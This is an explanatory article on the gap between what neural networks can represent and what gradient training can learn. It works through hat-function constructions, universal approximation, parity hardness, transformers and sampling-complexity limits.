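# Training versus constructing neural networks: what networks can represent and what they can learn from data

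## Background: what a network can represent and what training can find

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, then modifies the sum and passes it on. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan of layers, units and connections, determine which function the network computes. Almost every network in use today is trained, meaning that an algorithm started from random weights and adjusted them until the network's outputs fitted a collection of examples. A constructed network gets its weights in some other way, for instance from a person who works out what each unit should do.

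Proofs from 1989 show that networks with enough units can approximate almost any function, but not that training will find the right weights. A function is *representable* by an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it, exactly or to a stated accuracy. It is *learnable* by a training method if the method finds such weights with a feasible amount of data and computation. Many representable functions are not learnable by the usual training methods.

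### A small network, worked out

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a unit, or neuron, as a function that takes inputs x₁, …, x_d and returns σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b). The numbers w₁, …, w_d are the weights, and b is the bias, which people usually count as a weight too. The function σ is the activation function. Without it, stacking layers would not let the network represent any more functions, because a chain of straight-line functions is itself a straight-line function. One of the most popular activation functions is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

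A network of three such units can draw a hat-shaped bump, as Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, shows with explicit weights. For a bump centred at 2, the network has one input x, two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output y:

- h₁ = ReLU(x − 2)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x + 2)
- y = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

If x = 2.5, then h₁ = ReLU(0.5) = 0.5 and h₂ = ReLU(−0.5) = 0, so y = ReLU(1 − 0.5 − 0) = 0.5. At x = 2 the output is 1, and at any x below 1 or above 3 it is 0.

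This network has seven weights, counting the three biases, and a reader can say what each one does. The sum h₁ + h₂ is the distance between x and 2. The output unit subtracts that distance from 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Replacing the two 2s with 5s moves the bump to 5. The same method makes a bump around a point in d dimensions with 2d hidden units.

Other weights give the same hat function. For example, ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3) uses three hidden units and no ReLU on the output.

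### How training chooses weights

Training needs a set of examples, each an input paired with the desired output, and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A common loss is the squared difference, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight slightly against its slope: new weight = old weight − step size × slope. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently. The starting weights, usually random, are called the initialisation.

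Petersen and Zech describe a tiny network on which gradient descent can stall. It has a single adjustable number b and computes ReLU(b − ReLU(x)). Suppose the right value is b = 1 and the only training example is the input 0 with desired output 1. From b = 0.5, the network outputs 0.5, the squared loss is 0.25 and the slope is −1. A step of size 0.1 moves b to 0.6 and cuts the loss to 0.16, and further steps carry b towards 1. From b = −1, the network outputs 0 for every input, and a slight change in b doesn't alter that. The slope is therefore 0, so gradient descent never moves b, even though b = 1 would fit the example perfectly.

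One "dead" unit of this kind does little harm in a large network, but gradient descent can still fail to find good weights. The loss is typically not a convex function of the weights (a convex function has no local minima above its lowest value), so gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to reach the lowest loss. It may settle in a local minimum or near a saddle point. In practice it often does well, partly because of overparameterisation, the use of more weights than the smallest adequate network would need. For certain very wide architectures, Petersen and Zech prove that gradient descent does reach a global minimum. But it can fail to learn parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones) even when the network is more than wide enough to represent it.

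The purpose of lowering the loss on the training examples is to make the network do well on new inputs. A network overfits when it memorises its examples without learning the rule behind them. To discourage this, developers often add regularisation, a penalty in the loss that favours simpler weights.

### Networks for sequences

The networks above take an input of fixed size, whereas a recurrent network can take sequences of varying length. It reads one symbol at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At each step it uses the same weights to compute a new state from the old state and the next symbol, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.

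A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of attention layers and feed-forward layers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It compares a position's query with the keys of the positions available to it (in a text generator, itself and the earlier ones), converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and gives the position an average of the values weighted by those proportions. Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* borrows a description of attention as a "matchmaking service for words". A feed-forward layer applies a small network, much like the one worked out above, to each position separately.

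The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a transformer generates its answer one token at a time. Each run uses a fixed number of layers. A model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its answer gets more runs, and so can do more computation.

### The universal approximation theorem

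Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the best-known statement about what networks can represent. Let σ be any continuous activation function that tends to 1 for large positive inputs and to 0 for large negative ones. Let f be any continuous function on the n-dimensional cube [0, 1]ⁿ, and let ε be any positive number. Then there are a number N of hidden units and weights α_j, y_j and θ_j such that the network

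G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube. One hidden layer is enough.

In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, dropped the requirement that σ be continuous and extended the result to nearly all discontinuous functions f. The extension uses a weaker notion of closeness, under which the network may be noticeably wrong, but only on a set of inputs with small probability. Neither version covers the ReLU directly, since it grows without limit. Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken later proved a theorem that does, which Petersen and Zech present in simplified form. Under this theorem, for any reasonable activation function, networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. Polynomials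 fail because adding up polynomials of degree k only produces polynomials of degree at most k, however many units the network has.

The hat-shaped bumps give a direct proof for a function f of one variable. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces, short enough that f changes by less than ε within each. At each dividing point we place a bump whose height is the value of f there and which falls to zero at the neighbouring points. The sum of the bumps is a zigzag line that agrees with f at every dividing point. Between two neighbouring dividing points, the line lies between the values of f at those points. Both values are within ε of f(x), so the error is less than ε. Each bump takes three ReLU units and the output layer adds the bumps, so the result is a network with one hidden layer and known weights. The same method works in several dimensions with bumps over a grid of points,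 but these need at least two hidden layers and some care with how neighbouring bumps overlap.

Cybenko proves by contradiction that suitable network weights exist, but the proof gives no indication of their values. If sums of units could not approximate every continuous function, then by a result from functional analysis there would be a way of weighting the points of the cube, with positive and negative amounts, that is not zero everywhere but makes every possible unit average to zero. Very steep units are almost exactly 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so this weighting would also have to give a total of zero to each side of every plane. Cybenko shows that only the all-zero weighting does this, which contradicts the assumption.

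The theorem gives no bound on the size of the network. Approximating a function whose slope never exceeds 1 to within 0.01 takes about a hundred bumps in one dimension. In ten dimensions, a grid with the same spacing has more than 10²⁰ points. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Later work has derived approximation rates, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys. For functions of d variables with s bounded derivatives, deep ReLU networks with n weights can reach an error of order n^(−s/d), up to logarithmic factors. Leaving aside constants, which can be large, an error of 0.01 in ten dimensions takes about 10²⁰ weights when s = 1, but only about a hundred for a smoother function with s = 10.

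The theorem also involves no training data and no procedure for finding the weights, and it does not constrain the network's output outside the region where the approximation holds. Hornik and colleagues still concluded that when a network fails at a task, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or an output that the input does not determine.

The number of units can also be misleading. Petersen and Zech include a theorem that a network of fixed size can reach any desired accuracy with one specially designed activation function. Because the number of weights is fixed, all the information about the target must be stored in the digits of those weights.

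### Recurrent networks as general computers

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can, also by storing information in digits. For every Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with unlimited memory, there is a finite recurrent network with rational weights that simulates it. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program.

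The construction simulates a machine whose memory consists of two stacks, piles of symbols from which the machine can only take the top one. It encodes a whole stack of bits as a single number q by writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, then reading these as the digits after the point in base 4. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the top bit, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, so in this example 1.25 becomes 1. To remove the top bit, it computes 4q − 3 if the bit is 1, or 4q − 1 if the bit is 0. Here the result is 1/4, the code for a stack holding a single 0. To add a bit, the network divides q by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. A unit that multiplies, adds and clips can do all of this.

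Each stored bit takes two binary digits of q, so the theorem assumes numbers with as many digits as the computation requires. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits and would hold a stack of about twelve bits. The theorem also assumes unlimited running time. The network simulates the machine in "linear time", but *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that this means linear in the machine's running time, which can be arbitrarily long. Recurrent networks in ordinary use take one step per input symbol.

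Both assumptions are essential. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that recurrent networks with threshold units (units that output only 0 or 1), finite precision and a constant amount of work per symbol recognise only regular languages. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. Such a network can tell whether a text contains an even number of a's, but not whether brackets balance when they may nest to any depth. Like the universal approximation theorem, the 1992 result shows that suitable weights exist and does not address whether training can find them.

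### Where a representable function gets lost

A trained network's error has three possible sources, which Jiao and colleagues define using the following quantities. L is the network's average loss on new data, L̂ is its average loss on the training examples, and L* is the lowest loss on new data that any function could achieve.

- The approximation error is the lowest L that the architecture allows, minus L*.
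- The sampling error, which Jiao and colleagues call statistical error, is the largest difference between L and L̂ for any network of that architecture.
- The optimisation error is the L̂ of the trained network, minus the lowest L̂ that the architecture allows.

The three combine into one inequality:

L(trained network) − L* ≤ approximation error + 2 × sampling error + optimisation error.

The factor of 2 arises because the argument counts the gap between error on new data and error on training data twice, once for the trained network and once for the best network it is compared with.

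If an architecture can represent the target exactly, the approximation error is zero, and any failure comes from optimisation error or sampling error. The stalled network with b = −1 has only optimisation error, because the data rule out its answer but gradient descent cannot correct it. For an example with only sampling error, suppose the target is the hat centred at 2 and no training example falls between 1 and 3. Every example then has the desired output 0, so a network that outputs 0 everywhere has a perfect training score. More computation would not help, because the data contain no evidence of the hat. A perfect training score also proves little in general. Hornik and colleagues showed that, for activation functions that actually reach 0 and 1, n hidden units are enough to match any n distinct examples exactly. For some families of smooth functions, finite samples set limits that no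 training method can overcome.

The inequality gives an upper limit on the error, which can be far higher than the actual error. Its sampling term covers the worst network that the architecture allows. For overparameterised networks, the classical estimates of that term become useless, as Petersen and Zech note, yet such networks often predict new data well. The inequality also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training examples, so it does not cover length generalisation, which means being correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. A constructed network can be correct on such inputs by design.

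Theorists have often assumed that the optimisation error is zero, meaning that training always finds the best fit, and studied only the other two errors. Jiao and colleagues describe a newer approach that drops this assumption. It compares the trained network with an explicitly constructed one and bounds the gap between them. So far, bounding all three errors together has relied on a special setup, with many small subnetworks side by side and a form of gradient descent that keeps the weights within set limits.

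### Three ways to get weights

Training is the usual way to get a network's weights, and for most tasks it is the only practical way. Nobody can write down a rule for distinguishing photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but examples of both are easy to collect.

When the rule is known, a person can work out the weights by reasoning, as with the hat, or write the rule as a program and use a compiler to translate its steps into parts of a network and set the weights. Neither method trains on data, so there are no sampling or optimisation errors. Errors can still come from the reasoning, the compiler or the rounding of numbers.

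A language model can also construct a network. In weight-space programming, it reads or writes another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. This differs from asking a language model to write a training script, because the script still produces a trained network.

The difference between training and constructing a network matters for safety because it affects whether anyone can check what a system will do before relying on it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online *Resources for Chapter 2*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". They mean that, in the words of a review by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, nobody can "stare at 500 billion numbers" and understand the behaviour they encode. Trott has mixed feelings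 about the metaphor, because engineers know what they train a model to do, how the training works and the value of every final weight, and researchers have traced some of the mechanisms inside, but they mostly can't explain how the weights produce the behaviour.

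## Parity: a simple function that gradient descent does not find

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if an even number. The string 10110 has three ones, so its parity is 1. A person can compute it by reading the bits one at a time and remembering only whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Networks that compute parity are easy to write down, but gradient descent usually fails to find them once the string has a few dozen bits.

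Parity is hard to learn partly because knowing only some of the bits doesn't help. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so someone who has seen 31 bits of a random 32-bit string can still only guess the parity. Researchers often study a version in which only the bits in an unknown subset S count, and the network must learn from examples which bits those are. In full parity, S contains every bit.

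### Two constructions

A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise. One hidden layer of n such units is enough for n bits. Each hidden unit adds up all the bits, and unit k outputs 1 if the sum is at least k. The output unit adds the hidden units with alternating signs. For three bits, y = h₁ − h₂ + h₃, which covers all eight inputs as follows:

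| Inputs | Sum | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each additional 1 in the input switches on one more hidden unit, which flips the output between 0 and 1. For 32 bits, the network has 32 hidden units, one output unit and 1,056 weights, not counting the thresholds. Setting the weights from some bits to zero makes the network compute the parity of the remaining bits.

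ReLU units work too. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, place a narrow copy of the three-unit bump from the previous section at each even value of the sum. (Their written proof leaves out the bump at zero, which takes three more units.)

The other construction is a tree. The parity of two bits is their exclusive or (XOR), which takes three threshold units. One outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 if both are, and the third outputs 1 if the first two disagree. A 32-bit tree applies XOR to 16 neighbouring pairs, then to 8 pairs of the results, and so on down to a single bit. That makes 31 XOR gates, or 93 units in ten layers. The tree has more units than the one-layer network but only 186 weights, because each unit has two inputs.

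Parity was an early example used to argue for deep networks. In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, Nye and Saxe (2018) say that computing the parity of n bits takes on the order of n neurons in a deep network and 2ⁿ in a shallow one. The 2ⁿ figure is right for shallow circuits of AND and OR gates, but a single hidden layer of threshold units needs only n, because each unit can detect whether at least a given number of inputs are 1.

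### Starting training at the answer

Nye and Saxe tested whether training can find the tree. They set its weights by hand, using sigmoid units, which are smooth versions of threshold units. Then they added Gaussian noise to the weights and trained the network from there. The more noise they added, the farther training started from a known perfect solution.

Nye and Saxe got similar results for strings of 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits. For 32 bits, they trained on 100,000 batches of 1,000 random strings, a total equal to about 2% of the number of possible inputs. When the noise was small, training removed it and the error went to zero, but with more noise the error stayed high. The hand-written solution is therefore a minimum of the loss with a basin of attraction, a surrounding region from which training leads to it. Typical random initialisations lie outside that basin. Nye and Saxe plot the final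 error against the noise and give no single distance at which training begins to fail, but they describe the successful starts as "very close" to the exact solution.

In a follow-up, they trained only the connections the tree uses and kept all the others at zero. This enlarged the basin, but training still failed from typical random starting values.

Their other test case was the fast Fourier transform (FFT). The Fourier transform converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all the samples, so a single layer needs n² weights, or 1,024 for n = 32. The FFT computes the same outputs in several layers by reusing partial sums. Each unit has only two incoming connections, so the network needs about 320 weights for n = 32.

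Every step of the FFT is linear, so Nye and Saxe used a deep network without activation functions. This let them compute the exact loss over all possible inputs, which is equivalent to having unlimited training data. They also added regularisation to favour sparse connections. When the initial weights were close to the hand-written FFT, training recovered the sparse solution. From other initial weights, training found networks that computed the Fourier transform, but their connections stayed dense, and removing even the smallest weights increased the error.

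In 2018 no known linear circuit computed the transform with substantially fewer operations than the FFT, which needs on the order of n log n. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no linear circuit can use fewer (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). For a million samples this reduces the number of operations by at most a factor of four or five, and constant factors may cancel the reduction. The result does not affect the experiment's conclusion, because training did not reach even the older circuit, which needs more operations.

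### Why the gradient says so little about the target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on the parity of a random subset of d bits. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, several times more than they needed. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

Here +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, so the parity of a subset S is the product h_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ over all i in S. There are 2ᵈ subsets and so 2ᵈ possible targets.

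Any two different targets h_S and h_T are uncorrelated on random inputs. In their product, every bit in both subsets appears twice and cancels, because xᵢ² = 1. Since S and T differ, at least one random bit remains, so the product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and its average, E[h_S h_T], is 0.

Now take any network with output p(x), and let gⱼ(x) be the slope of that output with respect to weight j. With the loss ½(p − h_S)², averaged over all inputs, the slope of the loss is

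E[(p − h_S)gⱼ] = E[p gⱼ] − E[h_S gⱼ].

The term E[p gⱼ] is the same for every target. All the information about S is in E[h_S gⱼ], the correlation between gⱼ and the target. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in space, and gⱼ can't point strongly in many perpendicular directions at once. In exact terms, the squares of its correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most E[gⱼ²]. On average, then, each parity's share is at most E[gⱼ²]/2ᵈ. Adding up over all the weights gives the theorem:

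variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ᵈ,

where G² is the average squared length of the list of slopes gⱼ.

For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is about 1.07 billion, so the signal, meaning the part of the gradient that depends on the target, is typically at most G/32,768. In practice, programs estimate the gradient from a batch of m examples, with a random error of up to about G/√m. With 1,000 examples, that error can be about a thousand times larger than the signal. Reducing it to the size of the signal could take about a billion examples per step, as many as there are different inputs. At 48 bits, the signal is about as small as the rounding error in the usual 32-bit numbers, so even averaging over all inputs would hardly help.

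The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider affects the bound only through G. The loss surface is nearly the same for every target, except close to each target's own solution. The argument does not rely on local minima.

There is also enough data to identify S. Each example is labelled by whether the number of ones in S is odd or even, which gives a linear equation in 30 unknowns, each 0 or 1. A few more than 30 random examples usually determine S, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it almost instantly. In the terms of the previous section, the network has an optimisation error, not a sampling error.

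Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, extend the argument from one gradient to a whole training run. Their result holds for any initialisation of any network whose size grows polynomially with n, the number of bits. For large n, gradient descent with fewer than 2^(n/10) steps cannot beat guessing by more than 2^(−n/10). The theorem limits the step size and assumes random noise in each update, but the noise can be exponentially small.

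These results concern a target drawn at random from all the parities, so they don't by themselves cover full parity, which is one known function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can solve full parity. Abbe and Sandon have a result for single targets when the initial weights are independent random draws. This initialisation treats all the input bits alike, so a method that fails on random parities also fails on any typical parity. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training will fail on any fixed target that has too little correlation with a randomly initialised network.

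### Other targets and other inputs

Parity is an artificial problem with binary inputs, but Shamir (2016) proves in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* that the same difficulty arises when the inputs come from a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian. His targets are periodic functions of a weighted sum, such as cos(2π w*·x), where the direction of w* is unknown. A small ReLU network can represent or closely approximate these functions, but the part of the gradient that depends on w* shrinks exponentially as the dimension and the length of w* grow.

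In one of his examples, the learner even knows that the target is a cosine and only has to find w*. The loss has one maximum, at zero, and two minima, at w* and −w*, both of them correct. It has no false minima where gradient descent could get stuck, but it is almost flat except near those three points.

Depth does not remove the problem. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied fractal patterns that deep networks can represent with few weights but shallow networks need exponentially many to represent. Gradient training was likely to fail when classifying most of the examples depended on the finest details of the pattern. They conjectured that gradient methods cannot train a deep network to learn a target unless a shallow network can roughly approximate it.

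Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved part of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021). They showed that if three-layer networks cannot do even slightly better than a trivial guess, gradient descent on a deep network hardly reduces the loss. Their example is a pattern of 2ⁿ alternating stripes, labelled +1 and −1. A network with n layers can represent the stripes exactly by folding the input repeatedly. Near a standard initialisation, however, the slopes of the network's output vary smoothly across the input, so their averages over thin stripes of opposite sign almost cancel. The proof covers exact gradient descent with smooth activation functions and treats the input dimension as fixed. The conjecture would help explain why deep learning works well in practice, since on many real tasks a shallow network already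 does fairly well and a deep one does better.

None of these theorems relies on an unproved assumption, so the 2026 discoveries in complexity theory do not affect them. Results that rule out a wider range of algorithms do rely on one. Shamir proved such a result for networks that add up several ReLU units and clip the sum to the range from 0 to 1. For almost any such network, there is a distribution of inputs on which no efficient algorithm can learn it, provided the algorithm is unaffected by linear changes to the input coordinates. Gradient descent is unaffected by these changes if the data are first rescaled in a standard way.

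The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can refute random K-SAT formulas, that is, prove that a large random set of logical constraints has no solution. Shamir notes that a similar theorem follows from the cryptographic assumption that finding the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) is hard even when that vector is unique.

AI systems have undermined claims related to both assumptions. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) lists a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest K-SAT problems take exponential time. It also lists a quantum attack on lattices that runs in quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial. Neither result alone contradicts the assumptions behind Shamir's theorem, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial, and the lattice attack requires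 a quantum computer.

### Parity in transformers

For a while, it was unclear whether transformers can represent parity. Hahn proved in 2020 that, under two formal models of attention, no transformer computes it for strings of every length. Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer with ordinary attention can represent it, as *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) recounts.

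A simple design for strings of a fixed length n puts a marker at position 0 and the bits at positions 1 to n:

1. An attention layer weights all positions equally, which gives every position the average k/(n + 1), where k is the number of ones.
2. Feed-forward layers multiply this by n + 1 to recover k. At each position i they compute ReLU(oᵢ − |k − i|), where oᵢ is 1 if i is odd and 0 if i is even. The result is 1 at position k if k is odd, and 0 everywhere else.
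3. Another attention layer averages these results. The answer is 1/(n + 1) if k is odd and 0 if k is even.

The design becomes more sensitive to error as n grows. For n = 100, odd and even strings give final values only about 0.01 apart. A 1% error in the multiplier n + 1 can shift the computed count by almost one, enough to make the answer wrong. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, can enlarge the small gap between odd and even strings. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that in Chiang and Cholak's experiments this small detail had a large effect on whether transformers learned functions like parity.

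Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that this fragility extends beyond one design. The sensitivity of a function is the number of input bits whose flipping changes the output, averaged over inputs. For parity on n bits it is n, the highest possible value. Hahn and Rofin prove that any transformer that fits a function this sensitive on long inputs must be at a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. In their experiments, the minimum became steeper as inputs got longer for parity, but not for majority (whether more than half the bits are ones). *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects the steepness to the feed-forward layer, which has to approximate a function that goes up and down as the number of ones increases.

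Steep minima occupy a tiny part of the space of possible weights, so training from a random start is unlikely to end in one. Unlike the gradient-variance bound, this explanation applies to full parity, where there is no hidden subset to find. It also applies to other functions, such as multiplication.

### Parities on few bits

Gradient descent does learn the parity of a hidden subset when the subset is small. There are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits out of 30, so the variance bound allows a signal of up to about G/64, compared with G/32,768 for an arbitrary subset. Abbe and Sandon show that, as n grows, noisy gradient descent on full averages can efficiently learn random parities on k bits if and only if k stays constant.

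Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain where the signal comes from by analyzing a single ReLU unit whose starting weights are all 1 or −1. A single unit cannot compute the parity, but the relevant bits can already be identified from its first gradient. If all the weights start at 1, the slope for bit i depends on how strongly the majority function correlates with a parity of k − 1 bits if i belongs to the hidden subset, or k + 1 bits if it doesn't. These two correlations differ by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2), which separates relevant bits from irrelevant ones. For n = 30, that is roughly 1/30 when k = 3, but 1/900 when k = 5. The proof requires starting weights of 1 or −1, though other random starts worked as well in their experiments.

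During such a run the error stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) describes gradual progress towards the right subset, with the error not reflecting this progress at first. A flat loss curve therefore does not show that training has failed, because the run may only need more steps. This is one reason to treat purely experimental failures with some caution.

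### Teaching the intermediate steps

Another way to make parity learnable is to supply the answers to its parts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The input was a group of k images, and the target was the parity of their slopes. One subnetwork gave each image a score, and another combined the scores.

When training used only the final answer, the network learned for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely from k = 3 onward, even after 20,000 steps. It reached a good solution within 2,500 steps when the loss also included the correct slope of each image. Gülçehre and Bengio had seen a similar failure in an earlier experiment of this kind and attributed it to local minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead measured the gradients at the start of training and found that, from k = 3 onward, random variation between examples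 almost completely hid the useful signal.

The same approach breaks full parity into easy pieces. Suppose the training data for 32 bits include the output of every gate in the XOR tree. Each gate at the bottom computes the parity of 2 of the 32 bits. There are only 496 such pairs, so the bound allows a signal of up to about G/22. The outputs of these gates are also independent random bits, so the same reasoning applies at the next level up. The intermediate outputs therefore replace one hopeless problem with 31 of the kind that Barak and colleagues show to be learnable.

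A chain of thought can play this role for a transformer. After each bit, the model writes the parity so far, so every step depends on just two bits, the last result and the next input. Hahn and Rofin found that the minima are far less steep when the transformer works this way. But somebody has to provide the intermediate answers during training, and for a hidden subset that requires already knowing the subset.

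### A network designed to learn

The negative results for parity assume gradients averaged over many examples. Abbe and Sandon prove that this limit does not apply when stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a single example at each step. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then SGD can learn the same class to practically the same accuracy on some polynomial-size network with a particular initialisation. This includes the parities that full gradient descent fails to learn.

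Batch size matters because the gradient from one example contains the details of that example, whereas averaging blends the details of many examples. Abbe and Sandon use single-example gradients to make SGD emulate another learning algorithm. Part of their network acts as memory, storing bits in its weights. Each update changes the stored bits, and the network's structure ensures that these changes follow the steps of the chosen algorithm. For parity, that algorithm could be a version of Gaussian elimination.

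In Nye and Saxe's experiment, the starting weights nearly contained the answer. Abbe and Sandon's starting weights do not depend on which parity is the target, but they encode a method for finding it, which somebody must first know and then translate into connections and weights. One such network can cover every class that is learnable within fixed polynomial limits on time and examples, but its designer must still build in a general-purpose learning algorithm. The designer therefore constructs the architecture and the initialisation instead of the final weights, and gradient descent only runs the program they encode.

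The design tolerates small errors in the updates, but Abbe and Sandon also show that SGD with small steps fails on parities if it starts from randomly perturbed weights and adds enough noise to each update, as long as the loss is not too sensitive to small changes in the weights. They see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with its emulation by SGD. The emulation theorem matters mainly because it means nobody can prove that SGD on neural networks is unable to learn some efficiently learnable function without restricting the architecture, the initialisation, the noise or the batch size. Malach and colleagues add that, for the same reason, hardness results for SGD that uses one example per step would have to rest on unproved assumptions like those about K-SAT and lattices.

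## Smooth functions from samples: accuracy that networks can reach and training cannot

Engineers often train a network to replace a simulation that can take hours to run. The simulation takes d settings and returns a number. The engineers run it at m combinations of settings, train a network on the results and use the network for all other combinations. Mathematically, the target is a function f on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, and the training data are its values at m points.

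A few dozen examples are enough to determine a 30-bit parity, yet gradient descent fails to find it. For functions on a cube, learning can instead fail because of sampling error. Small networks can represent functions that no algorithm can recover from a realistic number of samples, because very different functions have the same values at the sampled points.

### A spike between the samples

Suppose an algorithm may ask for the value of f at five points between 0 and 1. Divide the interval into ten slots of width 0.1. Five points can fall inside at most five slots, so at least five slots are empty. If the slot from 0.3 to 0.4 is one of them, a narrow version of the three-unit hat from the first section fits exactly inside it:

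s(x) = 20·ReLU(x − 0.3) − 40·ReLU(x − 0.35) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.4).

This function is 1 at x = 0.35 and 0 everywhere outside the slot, so all five sampled values are 0. They would also be 0 if the target were −s or zero everywhere, so the algorithm must return the same answer in all three cases. The value it returns at 0.35 must differ by at least 1 from 1 or from −1.

Choosing the points more cleverly does not help. An algorithm that chooses each point based on earlier values gets only zeros until it hits the spike, so until then it picks the same points as it would for the zero function. Random points can hit the spike, but if the spike's slot and sign are also random, any five points miss it at least half the time. With m samples, the same argument works with 2m slots and a spike whose largest weight is 8m.

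In d dimensions the spike needs two hidden layers. The first makes one hat for each coordinate. The second adds up the hats, subtracts d − 1 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The output is zero unless every coordinate lies under its hat, so the spike sits inside a small cube. In ten dimensions this takes 32 ReLU units. The spike could sit in any of ten billion separate cubes of side 0.1, and an algorithm would need a sample in nearly all of them to be confident of finding the spike. A person who knew its position could write down the network without any samples.

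### The theory-to-practice gap

*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) uses such spikes to compare how fast the error can fall as the network grows with how fast it can fall as the number of samples grows.

The first rate defines the class of target functions. For a positive number α, the class contains every function f on the cube, with values between −1 and 1, such that for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights is within n^(−α) of f at every point. With α = 2, for example, doubling the number of weights divides the permitted error by four. The networks have at most L layers, counting the output layer, and their weights are no larger than about n^θ, which is a constant limit when θ = 0.

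The second rate, β, describes the best possible algorithm. It is the largest exponent for which some algorithm, given m values of f, guarantees an error of at most a constant times m^(−β) for every function in the class. One might hope that n samples would be enough to fix n weights, which would make β equal to α. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that, for L ≥ 3,

β = (1/d) · α / (α + θL + ⌊L/2⌋),

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. However large α is, β stays below 1/d. If there is no limit on depth, β is 0.

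For example, consider ten dimensions, three layers and θ = 0, ignoring constant factors. When α = 1, a network with 100 weights can come within 0.01 of the target, but β is 1/20, so finding such a network takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. When α = 2, ten weights are enough, but finding the network still takes about 10³⁰ samples. The number of samples never falls below 10²⁰, however large α is. The difference between the two rates is called the *theory-to-practice gap*.

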